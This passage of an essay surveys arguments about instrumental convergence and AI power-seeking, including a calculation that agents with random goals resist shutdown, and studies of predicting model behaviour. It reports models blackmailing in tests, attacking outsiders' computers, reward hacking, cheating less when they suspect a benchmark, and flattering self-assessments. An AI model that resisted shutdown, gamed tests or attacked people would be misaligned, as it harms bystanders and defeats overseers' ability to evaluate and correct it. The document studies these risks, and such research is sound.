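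Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that what models learn from text makes extreme misalignment less likely. Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living human tumours to test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, to suppose that it was such a system. It listed sensible strategies and, when he suggested the tumours, refused, saying that its goal would be to reduce suffering.

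Thorstad is probably right that the kind of mistake Russell describes is much more likely when designers have to write a goal as a simple formula. But GPT-4o's answer is better evidence of what it understood than of what a more powerful system would do. Claude Sonnet 4 also understood ethical dilemmas well and still resorted to blackmail in some tests. Thorstad adds that broad training should make a system less likely to learn the wrong goal, the way a simple game-playing agent learned to collect keys when it was supposed to open chests. This is plausible for situations similar to those in training. In unfamiliar ones, observers may have to predict behaviour from what would be useful for almost any goal.

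### The case for instrumental convergence

Suppose an AI system's only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It will probably calculate more if it continues to exist and nobody changes its goal. It could also calculate more with greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom argued that these five things would help agents with a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them.

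Such an agent might keep acquiring resources even if its goal were modest. If it wanted exactly 32 paperclips, it could make them and then acquire more resources to check that there were 32. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but Bostrom thought the agent would continue as long as it had nothing better to do and checking had no relevant downside.

If Bostrom's thesis is right, a machine with no fear of death could still try to stop people from switching it off, simply because it has work left to do. This matters for prediction because people who know that the machine lacks this fear may assume that it won't resist.

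Bostrom qualified the convergence thesis in several ways. Software that can copy itself may care little about the survival of any particular copy. An agent with reliable advisers may not need to become more intelligent, and one that arrives late may find that its rivals have already taken the resources. Convergence is also another form of outcome prediction. We can use it to predict what agents will seek but not how they will get it, because a superintelligence might use methods that would not readily occur to people.

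### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Much of the criticism concerns the step from "this would help" to "the agent will try to get it". The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is very unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he might fail. Some reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires.

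Thorstad adds that most agents have more than one goal. He would find money useful but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To show that AI systems will disempower humanity, one would have to show that they will pursue power and do so to a catastrophic degree. A small flaw in a system's values would not be enough, because the system could still care too much about people to disempower them.

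Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative. For example, whatever someone wants, they are more likely to achieve it if they cook and eat people than if they cook and eat poison, but this is no reason to fear them. Similarly, acquiring extreme amounts of resources serves almost any goal better than acquiring none, but that would be worrying only if agents often had to choose between the two.

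The relevant alternative to acquiring vast resources is usually acquiring a moderate amount, which serves many goals just as well. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. Bostrom could reply that the agent might spend the rest on making sure it gets the gum, just as a paperclip-making agent might use extra resources to make sure of its paperclips. But seeking a million dollars takes time and can go wrong, so it might make the agent less likely to get the gum.

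Sharadin's argument is harder to apply to goals without an upper limit, such as calculating digits of pi. He replies that nobody has shown that most possible goals are like this. He also argues that even if vast resources would help with such a goal, trying to get them may be riskier than trying to get a moderate amount. These replies give good reason to doubt that convergence holds for nearly every goal and situation. They are less reassuring about a system that has an unlimited goal and can gain resources easily.

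### What random goals would favour

Gallow also tested the thesis mathematically. He imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia, with desires sampled at random from all possible desires, and asked which choices would be rational for it. Given any two options in a one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. Some options can still be more likely than others to be its favourite out of the full set, and Gallow found three kinds of choice that Sia tends to favour.

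Sia is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. An option with many possible results includes some that Sia likes and some that it dislikes, so its expected value is seldom extreme enough to be the highest.

Sia also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it will later choose between two prizes, A and B, and changing its desires now would make it choose A. Sia might care about the change itself, so there are three results to compare: keeping its desires and taking A, keeping them and taking B, or changing them and taking A. If each is equally likely to be the best by its present desires, Sia has a two-in-three chance of keeping them.

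Finally, Sia tends to choose options that leave it more choices later. If it sees a different prize on each of ten days and can take only one, the first has a 1 in 10 chance of being its favourite, so it will wait on the first day nine times out of ten.

Gallow did not find a general tendency to seek survival, intelligence, technology or resources. He showed that keeping more choices open can even conflict with survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Playing can lead to many more choices, so if Sia's desires are random, it will usually prefer to play. But this depends on Sia having nothing more to decide after taking the safe option, and agents that stay alive usually have more decisions to make.

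A reader of an earlier draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* made a stronger objection. Gallow had extended his result about pairs of options to whole plans, so that Sia is as likely to prefer one plan to another as the reverse. The reader pointed out that most of the best plans could still begin in the same way. Suppose there are ten plans, each equally likely to be the best, and nine begin with improving technology. Sia will still improve its technology first 90 per cent of the time.

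Gallow agreed that having more plans with a given first step favours that step. But he thought plans for gaining power might leave more to chance, which would count against them, and he had no idea which effect would be larger. The reader suggested a test case where neither effect applied, because everything was certain and better technology made each action more powerful without adding more actions. The exchange shows that Gallow's result for pairs of plans is compatible with strong convergence on a first step, but not how often real decisions have this structure.

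### When power is easy to rank

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends the thesis that they will. It defines an agent's power as the range of results the agent can bring about, including different probabilities of those results. If one option lets an agent do everything a second option does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first option.

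Survival roughly fits this description, because an agent that stays on can usually get the same result as one that has been switched off by doing nothing. Suppose that staying on allows it to bring about any one of ten results, including the one that would follow if someone switched it off. If each is equally likely to be its favourite, then nine times out of ten it will have to stay on to get what it wants. The tenth time, it does not matter, and the agent chooses at random. It therefore stays on with a probability of

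0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

Gallow allows that Sia may also care about how a result is reached. In that case, being switched off is an eleventh possibility, and the probability of staying on is 10/11, or 91 per cent. Both probabilities are high because staying on leaves Sia with many more possibilities than being switched off does. If staying on left Sia with only one possibility, both would fall to 50 per cent.

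Tarsney's definition covers information too, since an agent can ignore whatever it learns. But most real choices involve trade-offs. If an agent can afford either a laboratory or a ship, each would let it do things the other would not. Tarsney proved that observers who don't know an agent's goals cannot rank all of its options by power, so convergence often gives no prediction. He argued that convergence is more informative when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which would let it achieve almost anything it might want. If so, the prediction is strongest for systems far more powerful than any researchers have been able to test.

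All these calculations treat an agent's goals as random. Gallow accepted this assumption for the sake of argument, although he thought it fair to expect that training a system for a task would make it more likely to want to do that task. Training could make a system much less inclined to seek power than one with random goals, for example by teaching it to accept being switched off, or more inclined, if having more resources often earned it a higher score. Researchers cannot work out which will happen by logic alone, so they have to study the systems that training produces.

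## How well the behaviour of current AI systems can be predicted in practice

People can try to predict what a language model will do by asking it, studying similar models, drawing on their own experience with it, or testing it and extrapolating from the results. Researchers have measured the accuracy of each method, mostly in 2025 and 2026, but usually on different tasks, so figures from different studies are seldom directly comparable.

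### Asking the model

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared fifteen prediction methods on the same nine sets of tests, which covered behaviours including demographic bias, cheating, lying under pressure and breaking policies. In one set, a model answers a question correctly, a user objects, and the researchers count how often the model abandons its answer. Models do this more in some academic subjects than in others, and a good method should predict which. The researchers scored each method by the correlation between its predicted rates and the measured rates, so a method can score well even if all its predicted rates are too low.

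They tested six small or medium-sized models and three stronger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran these three with and without reasoning, which made twelve entries in all. The table shows some of the average correlations.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
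| The model on itself, from a record of its behaviour in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 on the model, from the same record | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, averaged, from the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

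Given only a description, the models predicted their own behaviour hardly better than chance. Some gave almost the same answer every time. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer, whatever the subject. The models did better when they saw the exact questions, but they then did just as well when the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of about themselves. Each model's predictions about itself also matched other models' behaviour (0.25) nearly as well as its own (0.27).

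The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was to make its answers more flattering. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description gave themselves rates about 15 percentage points lower than they gave AI agents in general. On tests of knowledge, where a high rate is good, they gave themselves higher rates. A model's assurance that it would not lie is therefore weak evidence, and people would do better to ask it how often AI agents lie.

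Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned from text how AI assistants tend to behave, and that their training doesn't reward them for accurately predicting their own behaviour. More capable models were not detectably better at this, although the data could not rule out a small improvement. Training four models on records of their own behaviour made them better at predicting the behaviour in those records, but it also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before the training.

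None of the fifteen methods involved asking what a decent person would do in the same situation. Asking this would have tested more directly the argument that human intuition is a poor guide to AI systems.

### Learning from other models

The most accurate method predicted a model's behaviour from the average behaviour of the other models, without querying the model itself. This average correlated with the model's own behaviour at 0.89 for cheating, 0.83 for knowledge and 0.73 for lying. On the two tests of whether agents follow a policy, the correlations were only 0.38 and −0.09, the latter no better than guessing.

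Blandfort and Pawar used these correlations to estimate how much of a model's behaviour is peculiar to it:

1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation possible given random measurement error. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 1 − 0.44, or 56 per cent. The estimates ranged from about 4 per cent for knowledge to about 97 per cent for the policy tests. The exact numbers depend on which models are compared, but the contrast is large. Models mostly fail the same questions and cheat on the same tasks, but they break policies in different situations.

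However, rates of reward hacking vary widely between models. Knowing how other models behave helps people decide which situations to worry about, but they still have to measure how often a particular model misbehaves in those situations.

Models also share many of their mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question about Colombian law chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. Two people who guessed at random on a four-option question and both got it wrong would choose the same answer a third of the time. At least one of the fifteen models tested was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

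Some of this similarity has an obvious cause, such as one model being built on another. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model from Google and one from the company Writer that gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although they have no publicly known connection. More accurate models also tended to agree more in their errors. Perhaps this is because most developers train on much the same text, or because some questions have a wrong answer that would seem right to any good reader.

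Because of these regularities, a person who has watched several models at work can anticipate how another will behave without sharing its outlook, much as a dog owner can anticipate an unfamiliar dog. This knowledge could quickly become outdated if developers changed how they train models, and it seems least useful for agents, whose actions can have the most serious consequences.

### What models say and what they do

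A model's choices between hypothetical outcomes are often very consistent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes in areas such as government policy and animals, and used the choices to rank the outcomes for each model. The rankings correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices that had not been used to make them. But the paper also reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour.

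*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to questions about their preferences with their choices in games involving money, a partner and the environment. The researchers looked at the final round, when a player has no future rounds to plan for and should choose the result it prefers. The results still differed from those the models' answers implied. The most consistent difference was in how much money the model ended up with, while the effects on partners and the environment varied between games and models.

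The gap between what a model says and what it does can appear when the stakes are high. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the computers of people unconnected to the test it was taking. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in simulated versions of the test, the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They saw similar results in models from other developers.

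People's words are also an imperfect guide to their actions. In 1977 the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein reviewed research on attitudes and concluded that an attitude predicts behaviour well only if both concern the same action towards the same target. Someone's opinion of religion in general, for instance, is a worse predictor of whether they will be in church on Sunday than their opinion of going to church that day. It is therefore unsurprising that models predicted themselves better from the exact test questions than from a general description.

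In the same year, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour using common beliefs about why anyone would act that way, and that outsiders who only read about the situation give much the same explanations. This closely resembles what Blandfort and Pawar found in models. But Blandfort and Pawar did not run the same tests on people, so we cannot tell from their figures whether models are less accurate about themselves than people are.

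People usually judge what others say about themselves against years of watching how they behave, and someone who breaks a promise risks losing friends. But a model's users often have no long record of its behaviour and no way to make it keep its promises.

### Inferring what a model believes

Observers can also infer a model's beliefs from some of its answers and use them to predict its other answers. This is a numerical version of Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer expects a system to act sensibly given its goals and information.

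In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number, the model's degree of belief, could account for all its answers to sixteen questions about the same case. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether another player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment would produce the higher result. They asked each question in a separate conversation. Some questions were about how likely something was, and others required a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet at certain odds.

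A simplified version of their formula is

odds of acting = (odds of the belief / odds of the threshold)^β

where the threshold is the lowest probability at which the instructions tell the model to act, and β measures how sharply the model responds to the difference. Suppose a model should test any patient who has more than a one in five chance of disease, which is odds of 1 to 4. If it believes that a patient's chance is one in three, or odds of 1 to 2, the ratio inside the brackets is 2. A model with a β of 3 would then act with odds of 2³, or 8 to 1, and order the test 89 per cent of the time. One with a β of 0.5 would do so only 59 per cent of the time.

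For the strongest models, beliefs inferred from some answers predicted the rest well. When a model answered a question differently in two cases, the inferred beliefs ranked the cases correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. These models were also more easily swayed by wording, and often required a higher probability before acting when the question described the action as a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models that the researchers examined closely for this effect, came closest to following the stated threshold however the question described the action.

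With the best models, a single question about how likely something was gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. A model has to estimate a patient's chance of disease to decide about the test, so its estimate and its decision should depend on the same information. Asking models about themselves worked badly in Blandfort and Pawar's tests, where the questions were different. To predict how often it will give in to objections, a model would need to know about a pattern across many separate conversations, none of which it can see.

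Smolin and Wilder studied single decisions with clear instructions, and their models only had to state a choice, not carry it out. Even then, the same model could give different probabilities for the same case on different runs. The researchers had two models reason about each case several times and asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from which piece of reasoning it happened to write. Seeing a model's answer in one run may therefore not be enough to predict its answer to the same case in another.

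### How people generalise from success and failure

Most people see an AI system succeed or fail at something and guess from that what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people making such guesses. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate.

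For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates. When they did, their revisions followed patterns that the researchers could partly predict with a small language model trained on the responses. According to this model, people were more likely to change their minds after seeing a wrong answer (46 per cent) than a right one (32 per cent). Seeing the system fail an easy question made people doubt that it could handle a hard one, but seeing it get the easy question right hardly raised their expectations.

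These patterns may be sensible for judging people but can mislead when applied to AI. In one example, the system correctly answered that David Hume based morality on sympathy. This made people more confident that it could tell which of two narrators had clearly done something wrong, one who stuck a knife in somebody's heart or one who took away a son's games for skipping school. Llama 2 70B got the first question right but the second wrong, which hardly any philosophy student would do.

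A more capable system can therefore cause more mistakes. Vafa and colleagues imagine one system that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees the second system solve a hard problem may trust it with all mathematics. They would use the first system only for arithmetic, so they may get more wrong answers from the second.

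To look for this effect, the researchers compared people's expectations with how eight systems actually performed. When wrongly trusting a system was no worse than wrongly distrusting it, expectations fitted GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.57 out of 1. When misplaced trust was so harmful that a careful person would use a system only if 99 per cent sure of it, GPT-4 scored lowest. But the scores ranged only from 0.38 to 0.39, and the expectations came from the researchers' statistical model of people. All eight systems are long out of date, and a current one would be unlikely to get the knife question wrong. The study is better evidence of how people reason about AI than of the mistakes people would make about current systems.

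It was also about ability rather than conduct. People might make a similar mistake about character by assuming that a system that gives wise advice will follow it.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Testing a model is more reliable than asking it how it would behave, but some behaviour is too rare to appear in tests. If a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it. Yet if people have a billion conversations with the model, it will do the dangerous thing about 1,000 times.

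*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use small tests to forecast rare behaviour. A model may refuse a dangerous request every time it is tested, but the probability of a harmful answer is never quite zero, and it is much higher for some requests than for others. Because a model assigns a probability to each fragment of text it might write, researchers can calculate the probability of a specific harmful answer, even when it is tiny. They can then measure how the highest probability they find grows as they try more requests.

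For example, suppose the most effective of 100 requests has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most effective of 1,000 has a 1 in 10³ chance. Trying ten times as many requests halved the exponent, from 6 to 3. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be 1.5 for 10,000 requests and 0.75 for 100,000, giving chances of about 3 and 18 per cent. A developer could therefore predict a serious problem before seeing any harmful answers.

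Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 requests, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of this kind, the forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer may still be able to use such forecasts to judge whether a danger is remote or likely.

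The method assumes that the test requests resemble those the model will later receive. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) therefore tested new models on real conversations. They took conversations between users and an older model, removed identifying information and the older model's last reply, and had the new model write a reply instead. An automatic grader then counted how often the new model misbehaved. After the model's release, the researchers counted its misbehaviour again in real use.

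Researchers predicted how often several models in the GPT-5 series would misbehave, using about 1.3 million conversations and covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from producing sexual content to deceiving users about the use of tools. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. When the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 92 per cent of the time. OpenAI's standard test, which uses prompts that had caused problems before, was correct 54 per cent of the time.

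Assuming that a new model would misbehave as often as the previous one also worked well. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better on average. It was more useful where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the assumption in 8 of 11 cases. The worst error was for a form of reward hacking that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They traced this and most of their other large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools responded.

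Developers may also want to see what rare misbehaviour would look like. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods of producing realistic examples of a chosen behaviour. None of the earlier training methods it tested did better than the simple approach of sampling replies until there are enough real examples and then training a copy of the model to produce more.

### Systematic and erratic errors

A forecast of how often a model will fail is more useful if the model's failures follow a pattern. Once somebody has noticed the mistake, a model that always makes the same one is easier to predict than a model that fails differently each time.

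Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two kinds of error by giving models the same task many times. They used the formula

error = bias² + variance

where bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always says 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. A model that says 10 half the time and 16 the other half also averages 13, so its squared bias is 9, but its variance is 9 too. Half of its error is therefore erratic.

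The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all now old, on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that were erratic. Longer attempts were more erratic than shorter attempts at the same task, although they succeeded about as often, so task difficulty does not fully explain the pattern. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were less erratic than those of smaller models on easy questions and tended to be more erratic on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy.

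This is compatible with the evidence that models share their mistakes. Many models can choose the same tempting wrong answer to an exam question, while attempts at a long programming task can go wrong at many points and in different ways. Observers may be able to predict that models will often fail at a certain kind of task without knowing which attempts will fail or how, much as insurers can forecast the number of car accidents in a city but not who will have them.

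Averaging many attempts reduces variance, but an agent can't do this with actions that can't be undone, such as deleting somebody's files. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence is limited because they believe the objectives in their tasks closely matched what people wanted. They acknowledge that bias could dominate where an objective is badly chosen, and reward hacking is a systematic failure of this kind.

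### Suspicion of being tested

Williams and colleagues point out that models sometimes suspect they are being tested and behave differently as a result, which weakens any inference from tests to real use. Anthropic looked for such suspicion in the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its safety audits. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company reported that suspicion had shaped a choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts, but gave little indication whether it made the model behave better or worse.

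In another LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts without the line and 7 per cent with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57 and 53 per cent. The author calls the results very tentative, and they come from a small experiment with a single task. If they hold more widely, a model will look more honest than it is in tests that it recognises.

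Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In AISI's investigation, Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. A developer who knows only that a model suspected a test therefore cannot tell whether it will behave better or worse in real use.

Tests that replay real conversations are harder for models to recognise, because the conversations contain few signs of a test. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as rarely in replayed conversations as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests. Agents are harder to test this way, because a realistic replay must also reproduce the files, websites and other programs that an agent would encounter.
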